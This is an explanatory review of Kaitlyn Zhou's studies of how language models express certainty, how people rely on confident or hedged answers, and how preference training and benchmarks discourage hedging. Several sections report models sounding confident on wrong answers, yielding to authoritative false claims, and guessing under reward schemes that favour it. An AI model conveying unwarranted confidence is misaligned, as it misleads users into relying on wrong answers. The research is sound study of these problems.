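# Kaitlyn Zhou on Language Model Overconfidence, Expressed Uncertainty and Human Overreliance

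## Background and the 2023 study of certainty in prompts

Kaitlyn Zhou is a computer scientist who studies how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, express certainty and how people respond to it. She did most of this work as a doctoral student at Stanford University under Dan Jurafsky. Her dissertation, *Broadening AI Access Through Human-Centered Natural Language Interfaces* (2025), treated designing these models safely as both a human-factors problem and a technical one. She had earlier co-written a 2016 paper on how people express doubt when they pass on rumours online. In April 2025 she announced that she would join Cornell University as an assistant professor of information science in August 2026. Cornell Bowers, the university's computing college, welcomed her among its new faculty in September 2025, but that November she still described herself as an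 incoming professor and a researcher at the company Together AI.

Her studies focus on what linguists call epistemic markers, short phrases that show how sure a speaker is or where the information came from. "I'm certain it's" is a strengthener, which marks high certainty. "Maybe it's" is a weakener, or hedge, and "I'm pretty sure it's" is a moderate marker. An answer with no marker, such as "The answer is A", is a plain statement.

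Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a batch of answers, 80% of them should be right. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

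Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), then gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 15 and 5 points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration, and underconfidence raises the ECE as much as overconfidence does. Linguistic calibration applies the same idea to confidence expressed in words, which is harder to score because a phrase like "I think" has no agreed percentage.

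Reliance is a person's observable choice to use a model's answer instead of checking it. People overrely when they use wrong answers, or use a model's answers more than its accuracy warrants.

### Fifty ways to begin an answer

Zhou's first paper on the subject, *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), tested whether a model answers trivia questions differently when the prompt begins the answer with a phrase expressing confidence or doubt.

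A language model continues the text it is given, so a prompt such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's" leads it to complete the answer. The researchers kept the questions the same and changed the phrase that opened the answer. They tested fifty phrases and also ran the questions with no phrase, which they called the standard method. The results matched neither of their two guesses. One was that a model might ignore the phrases. The other was that it might imitate the sort of person who talks that way, so "I'm certain it's" would produce more right answers than "maybe it's", with the bare question somewhere in between.

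The phrases came from the linguistic literature, the researchers' brainstorming and a small group of crowdworkers. Thirty-one are weakeners, eighteen are strengtheners, and one, the bare "It's", is neither. The researchers separately labeled factive verbs and evidential markers. Factive verbs, such as "know" and "realize", presuppose the truth of what follows, so one can say that a man believes Madrid is the capital of France, but not that he realizes it. Evidential markers indicate the source of the information, as in "I was told it's" or "Wikipedia says it's", and can signal either certainty or doubt. Zhou and colleagues coded "Wikipedia confirms it's" as a strengthener and "Wikipedia says it's" as a weakener. The second label is debatable, since few readers would hear much doubt in "Wikipedia says", and it affects what the averages mean.

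The researchers used four sets of questions: TriviaQA, a standard trivia benchmark; Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries; questions from the quiz show Jeopardy!; and CountryQA, their own list of countries whose capitals the model must name. They used 53 questions from CountryQA and a random 200 from each of the other sets. They kept only questions with a one-word answer in the model's vocabulary, so that they could measure the probability the model gave to the right answer. This favours common answers that a model is likely to know, which makes the size of the effects more surprising.

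### Accuracy after certain and uncertain phrases

The study mainly tested davinci, the largest of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Its accuracy on the same questions varied by as much as 80 percentage points depending on the phrase used. The largest difference was on CountryQA, where accuracy was 14% with "We realize it's" and 100% with many other phrases. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 42% with "I'm certain it's" and 56% with "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Averaged over the four question sets, accuracy was 47% with weakeners and 40% with strengtheners.

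Zhou and colleagues then tested the fifty phrases on TriviaQA with five more OpenAI models. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent. Eleven of the eighteen strengtheners are labelled factive, and the last column, calculated from the averages, gives the accuracy for the other seven.

| Model | Weakeners | All strengtheners | Factive phrases | Strengtheners without a factive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
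| GPT-3 ada | 7.9 | 9.1 | 7.8 | about 11 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 27.2 | 25.7 | 23.7 | about 29 |
| GPT-3 curie | 33.3 | 31.3 | 29.3 | about 34 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 46.8 | 39.2 | 34.7 | about 46 |
| text-davinci-003 | 64.2 | 58.9 | 55.5 | about 64 |
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 79.3 | 77.1 | about 83 |

The gap between weakeners and strengtheners is 7.6 points in davinci and 2.9 in GPT-4, the stronger model. Ada, the weakest model, shows no such penalty.

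The last column matters more for interpreting the study. Zhou and colleagues say that factive verbs drive the effect, and by this calculation they appear to account for nearly all of it on TriviaQA. Strengtheners without a factive verb do about as well as weakeners in every model. The drop in accuracy is therefore better attributed to phrases that presuppose the truth than to certainty in general. However, three of the seven remaining strengtheners are evidential, including "We can see in the textbook that it's", which reached 56.5% in davinci. That phrase may raise the average enough to hide harm from flat declarations like "I'm certain it's", and there are too few phrases of each kind for the averages to separate the two effects.

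Evidential markers improved davinci's accuracy on three of the four question sets and improved all six models' accuracy on TriviaQA, though davinci's gain there was under two points. Phrases that cite Wikipedia or the internet had the highest average accuracy across all models and question sets, even though the citations were false and nobody had looked anything up.

Hedging is not a good prompting trick. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 62.5% with no added phrase, well above the average for weakeners, and only "Online says it's" did better, at 66%. On the Jeopardy! questions, no phrase improved accuracy. Most phrases of any kind lowered davinci's accuracy, and strengtheners lowered it more than weakeners did. Across the six models and four question sets, Zhou and colleagues found only six phrases that did significantly better than no phrase.

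### Percentages in the prompt

Words like "certain" are vague, so the researchers also tested percentages. They took seven sentence patterns, such as "I'm 90% sure it's", filled each with 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100%, and ran them on 50 questions from each dataset. Accuracy did not correspond to the stated percentage. On TriviaQA, prompts with "I'm 90% sure it's" produced the right answer 57% of the time. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.30 to 0.50.

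The researchers calculated these large errors from confidence levels that they had written into the prompts, not levels that the model produced. A model that ignored the number and was equally accurate at all seven levels would have an ECE between 0.31 and 0.50, whatever its accuracy, and the reported range is almost exactly the same. To get a perfect score, a model would have to give wrong answers nine times in ten after "I'm 10% sure it's", which no user wants. The figures are good evidence that the number in the prompt is a poor guide to the answer's accuracy, but they are not evidence of whether the model can judge how likely it is to be right.

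Performance usually peaked when the prompt expressed between 70% and 90% certainty, then fell at 100%. In 21 of 28 comparisons (seven patterns on each of four question sets), the model assigned less probability to the right answer at 100% than at 90%. Performance also dropped sharply at 0%, which is easier to understand.

To explain the fall at 100%, Zhou and colleagues examined how people use "100%" in the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They excluded computer code and read a sample of 100 instances. Of these, 44 included a negation, and half of those expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three expressed complete certainty. A model that has learned this pattern may associate "100%" with doubt.

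### The proposed explanation

Confident openings might lead to worse answers because the strengtheners are unusual phrases and models handle unusual text badly. Earlier research had found that prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, work poorly. Zhou and colleagues computed the perplexity of each phrase and found no relation to accuracy on TriviaQA (a correlation of −0.03), which rules out rarity as the main cause.

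They next checked whether weakeners raised the probability the model gave to the right answer. Among the questions that davinci got right, this probability was slightly lower after weakeners on three of the four sets (53% against 55% on TriviaQA, for instance). After weakeners, probability was also spread more evenly over the other candidates. Entropy, which is higher when probability is more evenly spread, was higher on all four sets, at 2.98 against 2.92 on TriviaQA and 3.08 against 2.88 on CountryQA. This does not explain the difference in accuracy, since a more even spread among the other candidates does not by itself make the right answer the most probable.

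Finally, the researchers counted phrases of certainty and doubt in the Pile, a collection of training text, using the part that comes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Certainty phrases appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while hedges appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. For example, people asking for help write "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people providing it write "I think this should work for you". A model trained on such text could learn to associate confident phrasing with someone who lacks the answer and hedged phrasing with someone who is about to give it.

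The evidence for this explanation is weaker for certainty phrases than the totals suggest, because one phrase, "I know", supplies 245 of the 280 in questions and 69 of the 104 in answers. Without it, the rate is about 34.5 per million words in both. "I'm sure" is only slightly more common in questions (17.5 against 15.0, excluding the spelling "I am sure"), and "it must be" is nearly twice as common in answers. The "I know" count may still be relevant, since "know" is a factive verb and factive phrases lowered accuracy in the experiment, but it does not support a general rule about certainty. The evidence for hedges is stronger. Even without "I think", the most common hedge, they are about twice as frequent in answers as in questions.

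Even with cleaner counts, this would be a correlation between a pattern in one body of text and a pattern in how certain models behave, and other factors could produce either or both. OpenAI also did not train GPT-3 on the Pile, so the Pile is only a stand-in for its training data. Showing a cause would require training otherwise identical models on text with different proportions of "I know" in questions and answers, and checking whether the accuracy gap changed with those proportions. Zhou and colleagues did not attempt this, and they say only that the associations "may suggest" that models mimic how people write.

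### How newer models respond to a user's certainty

The newest model in the 2023 study is GPT-4, and later work has produced different results on how models interpret these phrases. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that models assign high probabilities to phrases like "almost certain" and low ones to phrases of doubt, in roughly the order that people do. A model that orders the phrases this way may still not respond sensibly to them. The best evidence on how models respond comes from Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*.

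In their test, the user states a false claim, such as "The capital of France is London", worded in 19 different ways. Some versions change the certainty ("definitely", "might be") and others change the source, the grammar or the tone. The model then answers two yes-or-no questions, one about the true capital and one about the false one. It counts as following the user only if it rejects the true answer and accepts the false one. The researchers excluded any fact that the model did not answer correctly beforehand. They tried about 66,000 such statements on 18 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 30 billion parameters. Sixteen of the models answered enough of the facts correctly to stay in the analysis.

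Weak claims persuaded the models significantly less often than a random ranking of the phrasings would predict, which is how a sensible listener would respond. Reports of what somebody else believes were also unpersuasive. The significantly persuasive wordings included commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appeals to authority, formal language and the tone people use with small children, but not expressions of strong certainty. So "might" made a claim less persuasive to these models, but "definitely" did not reliably make it more persuasive. The effect of appeals to authority resembles that of the false Wikipedia citations in the 2023 study, except that here the appeals move the model towards a wrong answer.

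Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and models with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), usually followed the user less often. One exception was a Qwen model whose instruction-tuned version followed the user about 18 points more often than the untuned version. Because every claim in the test was false, a model that rejects all claims would get the same score as one that rejects only false claims.

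These results do not overturn those of 2023, because the tasks differ. Du and colleagues attached the marker to a complete claim that the model could accept or reject, whereas Zhou and colleagues attached it to the start of an answer that the model had to finish. Nguyen and Salim (2026) report a result closer to the 2023 one in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They adapted 18 expressions from the 2023 study and gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims held up when the user professed anything from 0% to 80% confidence, then fell by 18 to 48 points at 100%. Nguyen and Salim call this consistent with the earlier finding, but they attribute the errors to the models checking whether X is true instead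 of reporting what the user said. An instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over four common ways of stating a belief. The drop at 100% confidence resembles the 2023 result, but the two may have different causes.

### Words supplied and words chosen

In the main experiments of the 2023 study, the researchers chose every marker. The results show what a model does after someone else writes "I'm certain it's", but not when a model would write this unprompted or how often it would then be right. Zhou's 2024 study took up those questions.

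In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 about fifty worked examples in which a weakener followed the answer whenever the model's probability on the right answer had been below one half. They then had it answer 100 TriviaQA questions in the same style. It was right 74% of the time when it added a weakener and 83% when it did not, so its weakeners carried some information about its accuracy. They repeated the test with strengtheners, such as "I'm sure", added when the probability was above one half. Accuracy was 80% with a strengthener and 79% without one, so the strengtheners carried almost no information.

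## The 2024 study of confident answers and user reliance

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how nine chatbots expressed confidence or uncertainty in their own words. They counted how often the chatbots did so and how often those answers were right, then used a trivia game to test how people respond to such answers. They also examined whether the way companies train the models explains the chatbots' behavior.

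### What nine models did in 2023

The nine models were text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, and Claude-1, Claude-2 and Claude-Instant-1 from Anthropic. The researchers accessed them between June and November 2023. The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam benchmark covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing would average 25% accuracy. Each model received all 284 questions with each of the 49 prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries.

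One of the 49 prompts contained only the exam question. Eight added an instruction to reason step by step, 24 asked the model to say how sure it was, and 16 asked for both. The researchers wrote some of the wordings and had crowdworkers and GPT-3.5 paraphrase them, so the results would not depend on one phrasing. To find the markers, they read the answers, wrote search patterns for the phrases they saw, and checked random samples of 100 by hand. After six rounds, the patterns were more than 90% accurate, and the list had grown to 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners.

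When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of answers had any marker. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 16%, and asking about certainty raised it to 65%. Across the 48 prompts with an added instruction, an average of 57% of answers had a marker of some kind, including 20% with a strengthener and 14% with a weakener. The other 23% or so presumably had moderate markers, such as "I'm fairly confident".

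Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners. Claude-2 was more balanced, and two of the smaller models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude-Instant-1, leaned towards weakeners. A preference for strengtheners does not by itself show overconfidence, because a model that is usually right should sound sure most of the time.

Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a weakener 32%. The markers were therefore some indication of accuracy, more than GPT-3's strengtheners were in the appendix to the 2023 study, but not much. Zhou and colleagues also report that 17% of all wrong answers contained a strengthener. Since about 20% of all answers contained one and 47% of those were wrong, about 9.4% of all answers were both wrong and strengthened. This implies that roughly 55% of all answers were wrong and 45% were right, compared with 53% right among answers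 with a strengthener.

The 32% figure for weakeners may be too low. Two of the most common weakeners were "I cannot provide a definitive answer" (1,931 times) and "I cannot say for certain" (1,795 times). Some of those responses may not have picked an option, and counting them as wrong would lower the figure.

The 47% error rate among strengthener answers is the paper's best-known number. It comes from nine 2023 models on these questions and should not be carried over to other models. The rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so a model that became more accurate would look less overconfident on this measure even if its phrasing stayed the same. Many of the prompts also explicitly asked for "a hedge or a strengthener", which few users would do. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, still describe models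 as struggling to use markers the way people do, but that is a much less specific claim than a 47% error rate.

### How people read a plain statement

Most answers to ordinary questions had no marker, so it matters how people interpret a plain statement. The researchers studied this by adapting a game from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). In the original, workers on a simulated assembly line decided whether objects were defective. They could accept the verdict of an AI agent called Marvin or press a button that computed the right one. Zhou and colleagues kept Marvin but replaced the objects with questions about country capitals. For example, Marvin might answer a question about the capital of Palau with "I'm certain it's Ngerulmud", and the participant would choose whether to rely on that answer or look it up later.

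They picked the capitals that rank as hardest on the quiz site Sporcle. This avoids a common problem in measuring reliance. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, counting how often people agree with an AI does not separate those who relied on it from those who already thought the same. Someone who has never heard of Ngerulmud has little besides the marker on which to base a decision. But this also makes the game a poor guide to cases where people know something about the subject and can tell when an answer looks odd.

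In a control group, 25 people based in the United States each judged 106 openings such as "I think it's...", with the answer missing. Since there was no answer to be right or wrong, this part measured how people interpret the phrases, not whether they rely on them too much. Participants chose to rely on strengtheners nearly 90% of the time and to look up the answer after about 90% of weakeners. They also relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, treating them like expressions of certainty.

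The results for single phrases are less tidy:

| Opening | Share who would rely on it |
|---|---|
| I know it's | 100% |
| I'm 100% certain it's | 96% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| It is likely it's | 68% |
| I believe it's | 64% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| It is probable it's | 24% |
| Maybe it's | 16% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |

"Likely" and "probable" mean nearly the same thing, but their reliance rates differ by 44 percentage points. Some of this is noise, since each participant accounts for four points, and one phrase ("I am not confident, maybe it's") appears twice in the results, once at 0% and once at 8%. But readers do seem to disagree about moderate markers. When a model says "I'm pretty sure," about half its readers will check the answer and the other half will accept it. Zhou and colleagues warn that heavy use of such phrases could confuse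 more than it clarifies.

The result for plain statements is the most important in the paper. If about 95% of answers to a bare question are plain, and people read plain answers as confident, a model can mislead people about its certainty without claiming to be certain.

I would expect the true effect to be somewhat smaller than 90%, though.

Participants saw plain statements mixed in with about a hundred other openings, many of which expressed doubt. A bare "The answer is" sounds sure next to "I'm not sure, maybe it's", but people whose chatbot never hedges don't have that contrast. The evidence on plain statements also comes only from this group of 25, who got no feedback. The later rounds of the game used strengtheners and weakeners, so they don't show whether people keep trusting plain statements after some turn out to be wrong.

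### Fifty rounds with Marvin

Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds each. In every round, participants saw a question and Marvin's full answer with its marker, chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer, and learned the outcome. Relying on a right answer earned one point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer earned nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would finish with zero points, as would one who never did.

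For the calibrated group, Marvin used strengtheners only with right answers and weakeners only with wrong ones. This is stricter than the usual sense of calibration, in which some hedged answers would be right, and it made Marvin's markers far more informative than those of the nine real models. In the first 20 rounds, Marvin gave the overconfident group five wrong answers with strengtheners and the underconfident group five right answers with weakeners. The last 30 rounds were calibrated for everyone.

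The table gives the share of rounds in which participants chose correctly, by relying on a right answer or looking up a wrong one. The middle column is the calculated score for a player who relies on every answer with a strengthener and looks up every answer with a weakener.

| Group | First 20 rounds | Following the markers, first 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 97% over all 50 rounds | 100% | 97% over all 50 rounds |
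| Overconfident | 76% | 75% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 75% | 98% |

The calibrated group learned quickly. Its members relied on 94% of strengtheners in the early rounds and 99% after round 20, while their reliance on weakeners fell from 7% to about 1%.

The design of the experiment explains nearly all of the drop to 76% in the overconfident group. Five of the 20 rounds had misleading answers, so a player who followed the markers perfectly would get 75%. The underconfident group got only 66%, which means nearly seven mistakes. Failing to rely on the five hedged right answers explains at most five of them, so these participants must have made other errors too.

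The last 30 rounds, when Marvin's markers were perfect again, give better evidence of lasting harm. The underconfident group got 98% right, with fewer than one mistake each on average, while the overconfident group got 86%, with about four. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people form a view of a model early and struggle to correct it after the model has been overconfident. They note that Dhuliawala and colleagues found a similar result in 2023 with confidence given as numbers.

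The overconfident group relied on 9% of weakener answers, all of which were wrong, compared with 3% in the comparison group. If the 9% covers all 50 rounds, each person made about two such mistakes on average over the whole game, less than half of the roughly four mistakes they made in the last 30 rounds alone. The rest must have come from looking up confident answers that were right. So the lasting effect of early overconfidence seems to be mostly lost trust, and only partly reliance on bad answers. Zhou and colleagues raise this possibility when they warn of long-term aversion to future models.

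The scoring may also explain why only one group recovered. Players who followed the markers lost five points in the overconfident group, but only missed a chance to win five in the underconfident group, which hurts less. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a special effect of overconfidence. "Long-term" here means 30 more questions in the same game.

The groups are also small. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered experiment on a similar question with 404 participants. Zhou and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude spammers, much as Bansal and colleagues dropped the bottom quarter. This raises the averages and could distort the comparison between groups. People who stopped trusting Marvin after the early errors would have scored badly, so the filter may have removed some of the people most affected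 by overconfidence.

### When reliance becomes overreliance

Zhou and colleagues describe the overconfident group as overreliant, though whether its members relied too much depends on the payoffs. In the first 20 rounds, they relied on 81% of the answers with strengtheners, although only 66% of those answers were right, and they relied on 73% of the wrong ones.

Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs c points, and looking it up earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, relying on it earns on average

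p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). In this game c is 1, so relying pays whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. At 66%, it earns 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points a question. A player who could see only the marker should therefore have relied on every strengthener. Cutting reliance to 66% to match the accuracy, by skipping a third of these answers at random, would have earned only 0.21.

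The participants did about as well as they could. Five of the strengthener answers were wrong and 66% were right, which implies 15 in total, ten of them right. Relying on all 15 would have earned five points. The reported percentages imply that participants relied on about 8.5 of the right answers and 3.7 of the wrong ones, which would have earned them about 4.9 points.

Researchers disagree about what to call this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By that standard the participants overrelied, since they accepted most of Marvin's confident errors, but the markers gave them no way to spot those errors. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information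 and knows the odds. People overrely if they follow the AI more often than this decision-maker would. Guo and colleagues separately count the points people lose by following the AI on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss.

Their definition fits the game only loosely, because it assumes that people start with an answer of their own, and most of Marvin's players had none. Under that definition, a rational player would rely on all of the strengthener answers. The participants relied on 81%, which would be too little rather than too much.

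This holds only if the penalty for a wrong answer is no larger than the reward for a right one. The next table shows what happens with larger penalties, for Marvin's early strengtheners (66% right) and for those of the nine real models (53% right).

| Cost of an error (c) | Accuracy needed | Average points at 66% | Average points at 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.32 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 67% | −0.02 | −0.41 |
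| 4 | 80% | −0.70 | −1.35 |
| 10 | 91% | −2.74 | −4.17 |

In Bansal's original game, workers gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, four times as much (a cost of 4). In the version that Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Marvin began at 80% accuracy, the break-even point, so always accepting its answers earned nothing on average. Under those payoffs, relying on 81% of answers that are right 66% of the time would clearly be overreliance. Even with equal gains and losses (a cost of 1), the real models' answers with strengtheners were barely worth relying on.

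The effort of checking matters just as much. Looking up an answer normally gets you the right one, so scoring a lookup as zero assumes that the effort cancels out the whole benefit. If checking earns the full point minus k points for the effort, relying is the better choice only when p is greater than 1 − k/(1 + c). With c at 1 and k at 0.1, the answer must be more than 95% likely to be right. So for a question that takes ten seconds to look up, the participants' behaviour would be overreliance even if errors did little harm.

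Zhou's participants played for points and had nothing to lose outside the game. People might well check more often when an error would cost them money or harm somebody. Every group played under the same scoring, so we can't tell from the experiment how much more often.

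## The role of training and Zhou's proposed remedies

Companies usually build a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, using instruction tuning to make it follow requests, and then training it on people's choices between pairs of answers. This last stage is preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually involves a separate reward model, which learns from those choices to score answers, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score well. In the 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues trace overconfidence to preference training, particularly to a dislike of uncertain language among the people comparing answers.

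### Comparing models at different stages

The researchers gave their exam prompts to three GPT-3 models: davinci (a base model), text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF). The first two used more weakeners than strengtheners, and text-davinci-003 did the opposite. Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed a similar reversal between the base and chat versions. But the chat versions had gone through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

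The case against RLHF therefore depends on comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, and anything else OpenAI changed between them could have contributed to the difference. One of the nine chatbots, LLaMA-2 7B, is also a counterexample, because it had gone through RLHF and still leaned towards weakeners. Text-davinci-003 was also much more accurate than davinci on trivia in the 2023 study, so some increase in strengtheners may have been appropriate.

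Zhou and colleagues next tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it 183 inputs, each pairing a question about a capital with one of 30 openings, such as "I think it's". The table shows the model's average scores alongside the choices of the 25 people in the control group of the Marvin game.

| Opening | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
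| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Weakener | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model scores plain statements highest by a wide margin, ahead of even strengtheners, so it does not simply favour certainty. Only weakeners score below zero. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn above all to leave markers out, which is consistent with how rarely the nine chatbots used one unprompted. When a prompt requires a marker, a strengthener lowers the score less than a weakener does.

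The size of these gaps is harder to trust. Developers usually train reward models so that the difference d between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

On that scale, the gap of 2.7 between strengtheners and weakeners would mean that people prefer the strengthener about 94% of the time, but the rate in the human data is far lower. One possible reason is that "I think it's", with no answer after it, looks unlike the complete answers a reward model learns from.

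### What the human raters preferred

Zhou and colleagues counted markers in four public datasets that OpenAssistant used to train the reward model. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but do not favor certainty.

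The data clearly support the claim about certainty but give weaker support to the claim about uncertainty. Each comparison has one preferred and one rejected text, so the counts imply that texts with a weakener were preferred about 47% of the time and texts with a strengthener about 48%. Both lost to plain text by 9%. That looks more like a mild preference for text without markers, and only the direct comparison between weakeners and strengtheners suggests a separate dislike of doubt.

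The counts also don't control for the content of the answers. In the paper's own exam data, answers with weakeners were wrong more often than answers with strengtheners. Raters who simply preferred correct answers would have rejected hedged answers more often, even with no bias against hedging.

A small bias in the data could still have a large effect, because preference training repeatedly pushes a chatbot towards higher-scoring responses. To show this effect, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on comparisons with and without the bias. Zhou and colleagues used existing data and models that were already trained, so they did not test this directly.

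### Later tests of reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *One Bias After Another*, because they kept the answers fixed and changed only the wording. They tested five reward models, including OpenAssistant's, on four sets of questions. Each answer appeared once directly ("The answer is...") and once after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They reasoned that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

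All five reward models significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the researchers hedged the right answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Differences in correctness can't explain these results, so reward models, including recent ones, are biased against hedging. This test does not show whether the bias comes from the human raters.

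Fein and colleagues also offer a repair. They average a reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) over hedged answers and over direct ones, and take the difference as a direction p, scaled to length one. They then remove that direction from the activations h before the model computes a score:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

After this change, the models scored direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had not. This is much closer to the desired behavior than rewarding hedging on every question. Accuracy on a general test of reward models did not fall significantly. Zhou and colleagues had suggested swapping preference labels in the training data, but warned that this might introduce new biases.

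*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern in numerical confidence scores. On five datasets, models stated too much confidence after RLHF, and every reward model tested favoured answers with a high confidence score. This does not necessarily show a preference for certainty, which Zhou and colleagues did not find. The test compared high with low stated confidence and left out answers with no stated confidence, so a penalty for doubt would produce the same result.

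The evidence is mixed. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models put uncertainty into words, cites a 2023 finding that RLHF made models' internal probabilities less calibrated but their stated numerical confidence more calibrated. Preference training may well affect internal probabilities, stated percentages and verbal expressions of uncertainty differently.

### Tests that reward guessing

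Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the tests that developers use to rank models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

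This account agrees with Zhou's about when the problem appears. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But the two accounts explain different behaviour. A multiple-choice test usually gives "I think it's B" the same mark as "It's B", so it discourages declining to answer but not hedging. Kalai and colleagues say that their paper concerns how a model decides what to say, and they leave phrasing aside. Both explanations could be right, since tests could encourage a model to guess while training with the reward model removes the "I think".

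Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is one point at 50% and nine at 90%. By the same break-even rule as for Marvin's players, answering then raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t.

OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), shows how much the scoring matters. The figures come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

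| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions if an error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The o4-mini model had higher accuracy, but the newer model made about a third as many errors, which shows that developers can train a model to decline more often. Still, 54% of the answers the newer model gave were wrong, so it guessed too often even by the lenient standard of a 50% threshold.

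### Committing to an answer first

Models may also sound assertive because of the order in which they write. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest that once a model has produced an answer, it continues with text that makes the answer look likely. They offer this as an alternative to the RLHF explanation and don't test either.

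Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. They gave three 2024 models sets of ten science questions, from high-school to expert level. One prompt asked for answers and an estimate of how many were right. Another asked only for the estimate, and the researchers collected the answers separately. With the second prompt, the expected calibration error, averaged over nine combinations of subject and level, fell from 25 to 15 percentage points for Llama-3-70B, from 39 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 18 to 13 for GPT-4o. Answering and judging in the same response seems to inflate confidence, at least when these models express it as a number. Preference training could still be part of the reason.

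### What Zhou and her co-authors propose

The 2024 paper mainly proposes that models hedge unprompted when they are unsure and use plain statements only when they are highly confident, since people already read plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more epistemic markers to preference data, training raters to notice their own dislike of hedges, and checking datasets with the search patterns from the study. Adding hedges to the data would make models hedge more often, but would not by itself make them hedge on the answers they get wrong. The fix by Fein and colleagues comes closer to doing this, because its effect depends on whether the reward model can identify the right answer.

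OpenAI's stated policy agrees with at least part of this. OpenAI says that under its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. This preference covers what a model should do when it is unsure, but it doesn't give plain statements a fixed meaning.

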